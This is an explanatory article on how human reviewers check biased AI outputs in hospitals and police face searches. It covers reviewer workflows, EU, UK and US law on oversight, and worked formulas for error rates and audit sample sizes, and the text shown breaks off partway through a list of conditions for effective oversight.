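# Human review of biased AI outputs in medicine and law enforcement

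## How a human reviewer is placed between a model and a decision

Hospitals, police forces and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to treat, investigate or release. These systems use a model, which is a program that applies patterns learned from past examples to new cases. A model might mark a suspicious patch on a chest X-ray or list stored photographs that resemble a face on a security camera. In a courtroom, it might produce a risk score, an estimate of how likely a person is to have a given outcome, such as missing a court date. Most of these systems are decision support, meaning that their output is advice to a person who keeps the formal power to decide.

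The reviewer sees the model's output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Some laws require a reviewer, and organisations have their own reasons for wanting one, including bias. Many models make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, and organisations rely on the reviewer to catch those mistakes before they harm anyone. An improvement in overall accuracy would not show whether the reviewer is doing this. If a radiologist corrected half of a model's errors, but only errors in men's diagnoses, the final diagnoses would be more accurate overall but no better for women.

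### One wrong output and a biased model

Suppose a model screens 1,000 healthy people from each of two groups and flags 10 people in one group and 50 in the other as ill. All 60 are false positives. The false positive rate is the share of people the model flags among those it should not flag, which is 1% in one group and 5% in the other. A false negative is the opposite error, in which the model fails to flag someone who is ill. A disparity is a gap between two groups' error rates or outcomes. Here it is four percentage points, or a ratio of five to one. Output is biased when its errors are systematically more frequent, or more harmful, for one group than for another.

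A reviewer who looks at any one of those 60 cases sees a healthy person whom the model flagged. The case doesn't show whether the rates differ between groups, or which group's rate is higher. An unbiased model also makes mistakes, and a badly biased one may well be right about a particular patient. Detecting bias requires counting errors over many cases, knowing the correct answer and the person's group in each.

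Deciding whether a difference in performance between groups is large enough to matter is partly a matter of judgement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which evaluates the algorithm behind the UK's national police face search, treats a system as equitable if its performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is small enough to be due to chance, or if the variation is "inconsequential" for the people concerned at the settings the police use. The last criterion requires someone to decide what is inconsequential and for whom.

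A false match in a face search harms someone whose photograph was already in the database and who happens to look like the unknown person in the picture. It does no direct harm to the unknown person. The laboratory also separates two reasons a group can appear too often in the results: the algorithm may confuse its members more easily, or the police may submit more pictures of them. A reviewer comparing faces could in principle correct some of the algorithm's errors, but cannot correct the police's choice of whom to search for.

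An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the model's output. The catch rate is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer corrects. A reviewer can also override a correct output. If these mistaken overrides fall mostly on one group, the review adds a disparity that the model did not have.

### Four places to put a person

The most familiar arrangement is approval, where nothing happens until a person agrees to the output. Police use of face recognition works this way, though at two very different speeds. In live facial recognition, cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist and alert officers within seconds. The software gives each comparison a similarity score from 0 to 1, and some police systems disregard anything below 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. According to a document published by a UK parliamentary committee, the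 officer decides first whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to engage with the person, and only then what action to take. The officer has only seconds to make the first decision before the person walks out of reach.

Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored photograph or video still with a database of faces. Because the suspect left the scene long ago, the check can take minutes or days. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around fourteen days without the software and typically minutes with it. That saves enough time for a slow human check, if a force chooses to do one.

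A clinician is usually in a different position, reading the case alongside the model. Both have the X-ray or the blood results, and the clinician can often examine the patient as well. The model's advice is one input to a judgement the clinician would have to make anyway. Some hospitals display the model's marks from the start, while others reveal them only after the clinician has recorded an opinion. The review takes as long as the clinical task, perhaps a minute for a plain X-ray and much longer for a complicated scan. A judge with a risk score in the file before a bail hearing is in much the same position, with a few minutes to weigh the score against what the lawyers say.

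A reviewer can also monitor a running system and have the power to stop it, without approving individual outputs. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* describes a pilot in Croydon, south London, in which police turned cameras on and monitored them remotely while officers in the street made the stops and arrests. A remote monitor can in principle notice a run of bad alerts and switch the cameras off, or raise the score needed to trigger an alert. But the monitor has only the length of the deployment to do this, which may be too short for a pattern to appear. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a log on the UK government's website, records one deployment at the Welsh port of Holyhead that lasted 48 minutes and another that covered ten sailings over three days, neither of which produced an alert.

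The last arrangement is review weeks or months after the output has taken effect, which stretches the definition of a reviewer. A hospital can recall a patient and a court can hear an appeal, but nobody can undo an arrest. The later reviewer can compare hundreds of cases and, if the records allow it, may find a disparity that no single case would reveal. The Holyhead log has columns for the threshold, the size of the watchlist, the faces seen, the correct and incorrect alerts and the arrests, but not for sex or ethnicity. Misses are even harder to study. According to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a live system that finds no match deletes the person's biometric data at once, and the police destroy the watchlist after each operation. An auditor can therefore review the alerts but cannot look for wanted people whom the system failed to recognise.

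### A police search for a face, step by step

Police have compared crime-scene pictures with photographs of people they have arrested for at least 120 years, as the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner noted in *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025). Facial search software reduces the number of photographs a person has to compare. UK forces and agencies run around 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's evaluation. Some forces also have a local system. The steps below come from one of these, which South Wales Police and Gwent Police describe in their *Policy Document for the use of Retrospective Facial Recognition Technology (RFR)*.

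An investigator sends footage to an identification unit, where a trained operator checks that the search has a policing purpose and picks the right database. The operator chooses the probe image, the picture of the unknown person used in the search, crops it to the face where possible, and may adjust the lighting, orientation and scale. If the software cannot find a face, the operator can alter the picture or the settings and try again. The operator therefore influences the output before reviewing it, since a different frame from the same video could return different people. The software logs the date, the time and the probe image. The policy sets no minimum or maximum time for these steps, but allows urgent requests outside 7am to 10pm, for example when somebody's life is at risk.

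Next the software returns a candidate list of the 50 stored photographs most similar to the probe. If no minimum score applies, the list contains 50 photographs whether or not the suspect is in the database. Even when the suspect is there, only a few of the photographs can show the right person. Most of the operator's work is therefore rejecting people whom the software selected because they look like the person in the probe.

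The operator can put two faces side by side or overlay them, and allows for factors such as poor light or a head covering. The operator also consults locally held intelligence, which could rule out someone who was in prison on the day, but could just as easily make a familiar name look like a better match than the face alone would justify. The operator may then declare a match, or decide only that the candidate *may* be the same person. The forces call this second outcome a possible match, and it leads to further searches of police records. South Wales Police and Gwent Police require the operator to record the search and its outcome, and they keep possible matches for later review. At Cheshire Constabulary, two members of staff check every match independently and then discuss it, according to the College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive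 crime* (2025).

The result then goes to the investigating officer through the forces' crime records system. The officer reviews the match for accuracy, compares it with any witness descriptions, and can reject it. The officer is responsible for whatever follows. This second check is less independent than Cheshire's because the officer already knows that the software and a specialist both selected this person.

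The last check is to look for other evidence. The Home Office classes a search result as intelligence, a lead to follow up, and expects officers to corroborate it before they act on it. South Wales Police and Gwent Police also tell officers to make enquiries that might lead them away from the person identified. This check seems the most likely to catch a false match, because it uses evidence other than the two faces. A third person comparing the same pictures may be misled by the same resemblance, but a shift rota or a phone record doesn't depend on how anyone looks. The check may take days, or officers may have little time for it. In one case in the government's *Police use of facial recognition*, the search produced an identification within 10 minutes and the police made an arrest within 24 hours.

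The forces' minimum monthly statistics count the images submitted, how many were suitable, and how many searches ended in a match or in no match. They do not count the matches that later turned out to be wrong. South Wales Police also keeps no breakdown of its reference database by race or gender because it says it has no policing need for one. This is defensible on privacy grounds, but it means nobody could work out from these figures whether operators catch errors equally well for every group. The laboratory's evaluation does not provide this information for the national system either, because it measured the algorithm's output, which differed between groups at some settings, and did not cover the operators' checks.

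### A hospital model, step by step

Arrangements differ between hospitals, but typically a radiographer takes a chest X-ray and sends it to the hospital's image archive, and a model analyses it, usually within minutes. The model may draw a box around a suspicious area, give a score, or reorder the queue so that X-rays with a likely abnormality come first. The archive normally stores this result with the image.

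A radiologist then opens the case and sees the image, the reason for the referral, any earlier X-rays and the model's advice. An urgent case may need an answer within the hour and a routine one within days, but the reading often takes only a minute or two. The radiologist can ignore a box the model drew, describe something it left unmarked, or ask for a better scan. The radiologist cannot easily undo the order of the queue, so if the model wrongly rates a patient as low priority, the radiologist may read that image correctly but late.

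The radiologist signs a written report, and the system logs who signed it and when. The report does not usually state whether the radiologist agreed with the model. Unless the hospital has set up its software to record that, counting overrides later means comparing the model's stored output with the report, case by case. The report goes to the doctor in charge of the patient, who may never see the model's output, only a conclusion that it may have influenced. That doctor can examine the patient, order more tests, and treat or hold off, and the patient's record logs each of these steps.

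Models that work from the patient's record put the clinician in a harder position. A program that checks for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recalculates a risk score as new blood pressures and test results come in. If the score rises above a set threshold, the program alerts a nurse or doctor, who may be busy with another patient and has to decide within minutes whether to go to the bedside. The clinician can start treatment, order tests or dismiss the alert, and many systems log the choice, sometimes with a reason. If the score stays below the threshold, nothing appears on the screen for the clinician to accept or reject, and the only safeguard is a clinician who notices unprompted that something is wrong.

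### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its failure to flag something, even when other available evidence contradicts it. Unlike in "biased output", "bias" here refers to a person's habit, which can be equally strong whichever group the patient or suspect belongs to. A reviewer can agree with a machine without showing automation bias. A radiologist who carefully examines a shadow the machine has marked, finds it suspicious and turns out to be wrong has made an ordinary mistake.

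The habit takes two forms. Researchers call acting on a wrong alert an error of commission. For example, a doctor treats a harmless shadow because the software put a box around it, or an officer arrests the man at the top of the candidate list although a witness described someone much taller. An error of omission is failing to respond to a problem because the software did not flag it. A radiologist passes over a visible tumour that has no box, or a nurse does not act on a patient who looks ill because no alert has come.

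Which form matters more for bias depends on the errors a model makes. If it flags too many healthy people in one group, they are harmed when reviewers act on the wrong alerts. If it misses illness in that group, patients are harmed when reviewers take the absence of an alert as a sign of health. Requiring a person to approve every alert does not prevent this second harm, because the model raises no alert in those cases.

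## What the law asks of the reviewer

Laws about human review mostly require organisations to give the reviewer training, information and the power to reject an output. They generally set no target for how many errors the reviewer should catch or for catching them equally often in every group.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed of these laws. Its oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices and many tools for police and courts. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the hospital or police force that uses it.

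The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* mainly binds the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which in EU law include freedom from discrimination. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

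The article then lists what the reviewer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The list begins with understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring it for anomalies and unexpected performance. This clause comes closest to addressing bias, since a higher error rate for one group is a limitation the reviewer ought to know about. A radiologist would have to learn about it from the provider, whose instructions must cover performance for specific groups where appropriate, under Article 13. But the provider may not know about it either. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied hiring software built on another company's general-purpose model. They concluded that the deployer can struggle to oversee the system when technical information from that company is missing. A hospital that buys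 software built the same way could have the same problem.

The reviewer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because someone can know about the bias and still have it. It is also hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective human oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but would need to watch reviewers handle wrong outputs to find out whether their awareness makes any difference.

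The remaining clauses are more concrete. The reviewer must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. In any particular situation, the reviewer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, which suits a clinician or a face examiner. The reviewer must also be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar, which suits someone monitoring a running system from a distance. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to count overrides or check which patients or suspects benefit from them.

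The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a deployer, such as a hospital or police force. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

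### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live and retrospective facial recognition. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to one of the Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the reason is that an incorrect match has significant consequences for the person concerned.

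The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the extra check may be missing where it would matter most. There is a practical case for some flexibility with live alerts, since an officer with seconds to respond can hardly wait for a colleague's independent opinion. The case is much weaker for retrospective searches. Cheshire Constabulary already has two members of staff check each match from these searches, although UK forces are outside the Act.

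### When the EU duties apply

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The National Law Review places law enforcement systems under the earlier date and AI in medical devices under the later one. Emergency triage of patients is on the Annex III list, so a hospital may have some systems under the earlier date and others under the later one.

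Even then, a high-risk system already on the market falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the units already sold. A private hospital could therefore install an unchanged older product in 2029 without taking on these duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

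Under the 2026 regulation, providers and deployers also no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use these systems sensibly. They only have to take measures to support its development. A second change may do more to expose bias. Deployers can now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. A hospital could use such data to compare the errors that its clinicians catch in different patient groups, but it doesn't have to.

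### Decisions without a reviewer

Older data protection rules restrict decisions that have no human reviewer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A separate EU directive has a comparable rule for the police.

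Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough to avoid the rule, an organisation could have a clerk click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A medical or criminal risk score that staff almost always follow might count too, even though a person signs the final decision. The European Commission has since proposed rewriting Article 22, but a compromise text circulating among member states in March 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the European digital rights group EDRi.

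The UK has moved further from a general ban. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its version of Article 22, and now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parallel rules for the police, in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Previously, the police could take a significant decision by automated means alone only if a law required or authorised it. That restriction now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data, and explicit consent can also satisfy it. Sensitive data includes biometric data that identifies someone, so face matching is still restricted.

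For other significant automated decisions, the police must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The police can skip all of these steps if, for example, complying would prejudice a criminal investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, but this review may come after the decision has caused harm. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying whether a particular kind of involvement counts as meaningful.

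The clearest account of "meaningful" comes from the UK's data protection regulator, in draft guidance. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making) expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
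- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. Having designed the system is not enough either. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

A radiologist who reads every X-ray alongside a model would easily pass. A sepsis program is harder to classify when it issues no alert. Under the draft's broad definition, a score below the alert threshold could arguably count as a significant decision with no human involvement, even if a nurse carefully reviews every alert.

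The guidance does not cover police processing, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from 13 November, the regulator still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

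### Medical software in the United States

The US has no general federal equivalent of Article 14. In medicine, the reviewer's ability to check the software's recommendations helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis of the recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

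A model that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition, so it is a device even if a radiologist can check its output well. The independent review test matters for software that works from patients' records. In its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends telling clinicians in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and what data its developers relied on. This could help a doctor notice that the developers had tested a model mainly on patients unlike the one being treated. The FDA doesn't consider independent review realistic when a decision is time-critical, which makes many sepsis alerts less likely to pass the test. In the January revision, the FDA was more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

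Software that passes the test is exempt from the FDA's checks on devices, which leaves the clinician as one of the main safeguards. The law rests on the assumption that clinicians who can see the reasons for a recommendation can judge it, but in experiments explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model's advice. The test also requires only that clinicians be able to review the reasons, and busy clinicians may not do so.

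A civil rights rule puts more of the burden on the organisation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation applies it to "patient care decision support tools", from AI models to paper flowcharts. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity but left this duty in place.

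This rule suits older risk formulas that add or subtract points for a patient's race, but it fits image models less well. A chest X-ray model might miss more disease in women even if sex isn't one of its inputs. The duty to identify tools would then not cover it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would have to find the problem some other way.

### A face match as a lead

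Police rules often limit what an officer can do with a match instead of specifying how to check it. The Home Office, for example, expects officers to corroborate a match. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will prohibit police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a retrospective biometric search.

A 2020 Washington State law prohibits police from using a facial recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion US police need for an arrest. Police can combine the result with other evidence, but deciding what counts is difficult. If an officer puts the software's candidate in a photo line-up, a witness may pick that person because of the same resemblance that misled the software, so the witness's identification adds little independent evidence.

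Under a 2024 settlement of a wrongful arrest lawsuit, Detroit police officers may not arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before holding a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The rule still depends on officers following it and on someone noticing when they do not.

The UK government plans to put its own rules into statute. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November after a public consultation, proposes specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies that use facial recognition and similar technologies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing overseers. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the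 new body could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government also plans to write a legal code of practice for police and require rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. As announced, the testing requirement covers the technology but not the officers who check the matches.

### The argument over requiring a reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies of this kind, including laws, proposed laws and official guidance. They took three broad approaches: restricting decisions made solely by machine, preserving a person's discretion to override the output, and requiring human involvement to be meaningful. The survey did not measure how well the policies worked, but Green drew on research into how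 people use algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies call for.

Green's second objection is that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. If a court buys a risk score with a known racial disparity, it can reassure critics that the judge is free to ignore the score, even if nobody has shown that judges correct the disparity. When a decision goes wrong, the court and the vendor can also blame the judge, who had no part in designing or choosing the tool. The FDA's test carries some of this risk, because software is left unregulated partly on the grounds that a clinician can review it.

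Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would be slow, and evidence from a trial might not carry over to routine work on a busy ward. It could also delay tools that would reduce bias, since doctors, police and judges also show bias when they decide unaided.

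One good reason to keep a person in the decision, even if they don't catch biased outputs, is accountability. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025), an article on fairness in the AI Act, lists accountability among the main claims made for human oversight, along with reducing bias and error. A patient or defendant can ask a named person to justify a decision, and an employer or court can hold that person responsible. Green's objection still applies if the person had no real control over the outcome.

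Another reason for human review is that it lets people contest decisions. A right to challenge a decision is of little use unless somebody can listen to the challenge and change the result. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO distinguishes this kind of human intervention, which a person requests after an automated decision, from human involvement in making the decision. Such intervention helps only those who know about the decision and have the confidence and time to contest it, and they may not be the people the model treats worst.

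A reviewer can also consider facts the model never had. A risk score may count a missed court date against a defendant who was in hospital that day, and a judge who hears this can disregard the missed date. This can make an individual decision much fairer, but it reduces a disparity between groups only if reviewers hear and believe such facts at least as often for the group the model disadvantages.

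These reasons are all compatible with asking for proof beforehand. The UK's planned bias tests would meet part of Green's demand by requiring evidence about the software. Meeting the other part would take a trial, held before any arrest depends on officers' checks, to measure how many false matches they reject from a realistic mix of correct and false ones.

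## When review can reduce bias in theory

A trial could measure the share of false matches that officers reject for each group of suspects. Combined with the model's error rates for each group, this is enough to work out how biased the final decisions are. A reviewer can correct most of a model's errors and still leave one group several times worse off than another.

### The error rate after review

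Consider everyone in one group whom a model should not flag, such as the innocent people in a police database. Let f be the model's false positive rate for them. Let c be the catch rate, in this case the share of false positives that the reviewer removes, and let w be the share of correctly unflagged people whom the reviewer wrongly flags. The false positive rate after review, f′, is:

f′ = f(1 − c) + (1 − f)w

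The first term covers the model's false positives that the reviewer does not correct, and the second covers new ones the reviewer creates. Each group has its own f, c and w.

Suppose the police run a model on 10,000 innocent people from each of two groups, A and B, and its false positive rate is 1% for A and 4% for B. If the reviewer adds no errors (w = 0), the result depends only on the catch rates:

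| Catch rate in A | Catch rate in B | Errors left in A | Errors left in B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 100 | 400 | 300 | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 20 | 80 | 60 | 4 |
| 80% | 50% | 20 | 200 | 180 | 10 |
| 80% | 95% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in each group, they spare 320 people in B and 80 in A, and the difference shrinks from 300 people to 60. But an innocent person in B still faces four times the risk of an innocent person in A. Whether the review has reduced bias depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters more. The difference is more useful for judging how much harm remains, and the ratio for judging whether the police treat the groups alike.

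If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in A and 50% of those in B, total errors fall from 500 to 220, which would look like a success in a report on overall accuracy. But the ratio of errors in B to errors in A rises to 10. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in A would have to catch 95% of those in B to make the groups equal. In general, if the reviewer adds no errors, the ratio falls only when the reviewer catches a larger share of the errors in the group where the model makes more of them.

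A reviewer who can flag people the model cleared may also do harm, because the model cleared so many. If the reviewer catches 80% of the model's 100 errors in A but wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 unflagged people there, 20 errors remain and 99 are added. The total of 119 is higher than the model's original 100. If the reviewer catches 80% of the model's errors in both groups but wrongly flags 1% of unflagged people only in B, the result is 20 errors in A and 176 in B, a ratio of almost nine to one.

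### Cases the reviewer never sees

A similar formula works for people the model should flag, such as patients who are ill. If the model misses a share m of them, and the reviewer catches a share k of those misses but wrongly dismisses a share v of the correct flags, the miss rate after review is m(1 − k) + (1 − m)v.

A reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot find the ones the model missed, so review can never bring the miss rate below the model's own. Suppose a model misses 100 of 1,000 ill patients in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B. Even a perfect reviewer of its alerts would leave those numbers unchanged, and one who wrongly dismissed 5% of the correct alerts would raise them to 145 and 335.

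The same limit applies outside medicine. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated ways of finding mistakes in payments under SNAP, the main US food assistance programme. Even a model that flagged every error it could detect would miss other types of error. Staff could find some of these by also reviewing unflagged cases in the ordinary way, though someone would have to choose which ones. But when the two methods were combined, flagged cases received no ordinary review afterwards, so if the first reviewer failed to correct a flagged error, nobody had a second chance to fix it.

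### Why one case rarely reveals bias

A reviewer who knew that the model was wrong more often about group B could check those cases harder. The reviewer is unlikely to discover this from experience, however. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases an auditor needs to detect a difference between groups. To tell a false positive rate of 4% from one of 1%, with equal numbers from each group, the sum is:

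(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.01)² ≈ 421 people per group

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which limits the chance of reporting a difference when none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it is real. The middle bracket measures how much the results in each group would vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a smaller disparity requires far more cases.

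All 842 people must be people the model should not flag, and the auditor must know this. Among them, the auditor would expect about 4 false positives in A and 17 in B. Sampling more people from B, where the results vary more, would reduce the total to about 760. A reviewer who handled four such cases every working day would need most of a year to see them all. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot calculate the false positive rate, because they don't know how many people the model correctly did not flag.

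Good review makes the remaining disparity harder to detect. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors in both groups, the final rates are 0.2% and 0.8%, and the same formula requires about 2,160 people per group. A study could instead compare the reviewer's catch rates directly. Telling 80% from 50% takes only about 36 of the model's errors in each group, but a model with a false positive rate of 1% has to process about 3,600 innocent people to produce that many. A trial that planted known errors would not have to wait for the model to make them.

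### What a reviewer needs in order to correct errors

To correct a model reliably, a reviewer needs information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) explains that an expert can have such information and still be less accurate than the model overall. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) found in experiments that people did worse than the algorithms on average but better on some sets of cases that the algorithms could not tell apart. For example, two emergency room patients might have identical records although one is visibly in much more pain. Lower average accuracy is therefore not enough reason to remove the reviewer.

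Reviewers may have the least such information about the group the model treats worst. For example, a doctor may talk easily with patients in group A but need an interpreter for those in group B.

The reviewer's errors also need to differ from the model's. A face examiner compares the same two pictures as the software. If poor lighting makes people in group B hard for both to tell apart, the catch rate will be lowest for the group with the highest false positive rate. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) proves that a person and a model together cannot be more accurate than the better one alone if one is at least as good as the other on every type of case. The proof assumes that the pair's error on each type lies between the person's and the model's.

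Even when the pair does beat both, the gap between groups can grow. Donahue and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of case, where lower numbers mean smaller errors:

| | Person alone | Model alone | Person using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.895 |
| Type 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Type 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.845 |

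The pair has the lowest average error and the widest gap. The increase in the gap is small, and it amounts to bias against a group only if the types of case correspond to groups of people. Donahue and colleagues also found that the pair's gap cannot exceed the larger of the two original gaps if the person is better on either the pair's worst type or its best, and the model is better on the other. This example doesn't meet that condition because the model is better on both. The pair also does worse on type 3 than the person alone, whose error was only 0.15. Donahue and colleagues proved that whenever a pair has a lower average error than both its members, its error on at least one type of case is no lower than the person's.

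Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person who is unsure how good an AI system is can be certain of gaining from its predictions. In their basic model the condition is:

γ < δ × s

Here γ is the highest covariance the person thinks possible between their own errors and the AI's, δ is the lowest covariance they think possible between the AI's predictions and the truth, and s is the share of the variation in their own estimates that is noise. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) If the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to run in opposite directions, any AI with some minimum accuracy will help. If they tend to run in the same direction, the AI has to be more accurate, or the person less accurate, to justify using it. Byun and Wilder compared people's predictions with those of large language models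 on forecasting and social science questions, and found that the errors ran in the same direction. Instructing the models to focus on factors others may have missed weakened this relationship but did not consistently remove it.

A reviewer who makes the same errors as the AI can correct few of them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items, and combining their judgements improved on the AI alone by just 0.4 percentage points. Reviewers may also miss errors that they could have corrected. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks related to AI safety. With the forms of AI assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Neither study compared demographic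 groups, but Shi and colleagues' result is a good reason not to use accuracy in place of the catch rate.

A reviewer can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of an illness, or odds of 1 to 4, and a blood test result triples the odds to 3 to 4, a chance of 43%. A model then raises an alert based entirely on the same test. The alert adds no new information, but a doctor who treats it as separate evidence and triples the odds again will put the chance at 69%. If the test is less reliable in one group, its errors will count twice for patients in that group.

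*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of double counting mathematically. When the person and the AI draw on mostly different information, the AI's advice helps despite the double counting. When they share a moderate amount of information, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. When they share nearly all their information, it is better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

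It is hard for a reviewer to know when to override an algorithm. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) considered the case where a person and an algorithm both give well-calibrated probabilities, so that events they rate at 70% happen 70% of the time. They proved that almost any fixed rule for combining the two will, in some settings, be less accurate than the worse of them. The exception is to follow the same one every time unless the other is completely certain. Even 95% confidence is not enough, because a reviewer who is right in 95% of the cases where they are that confident may be right far less often in those where the algorithm disagrees.

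This supports limiting the reviewer to correcting obvious errors, such as a face match to someone who was in prison on the day of the crime. Peng and colleagues argue that to go further with any guarantee, an organisation needs either independent judgements or data on how the reviewer's and the algorithm's predictions relate to actual outcomes. To address bias, it would need that data separately for each group.

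Finally, the reviewer needs enough time and authority to act. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight:

- the power to change the system or its effects;
- enough knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
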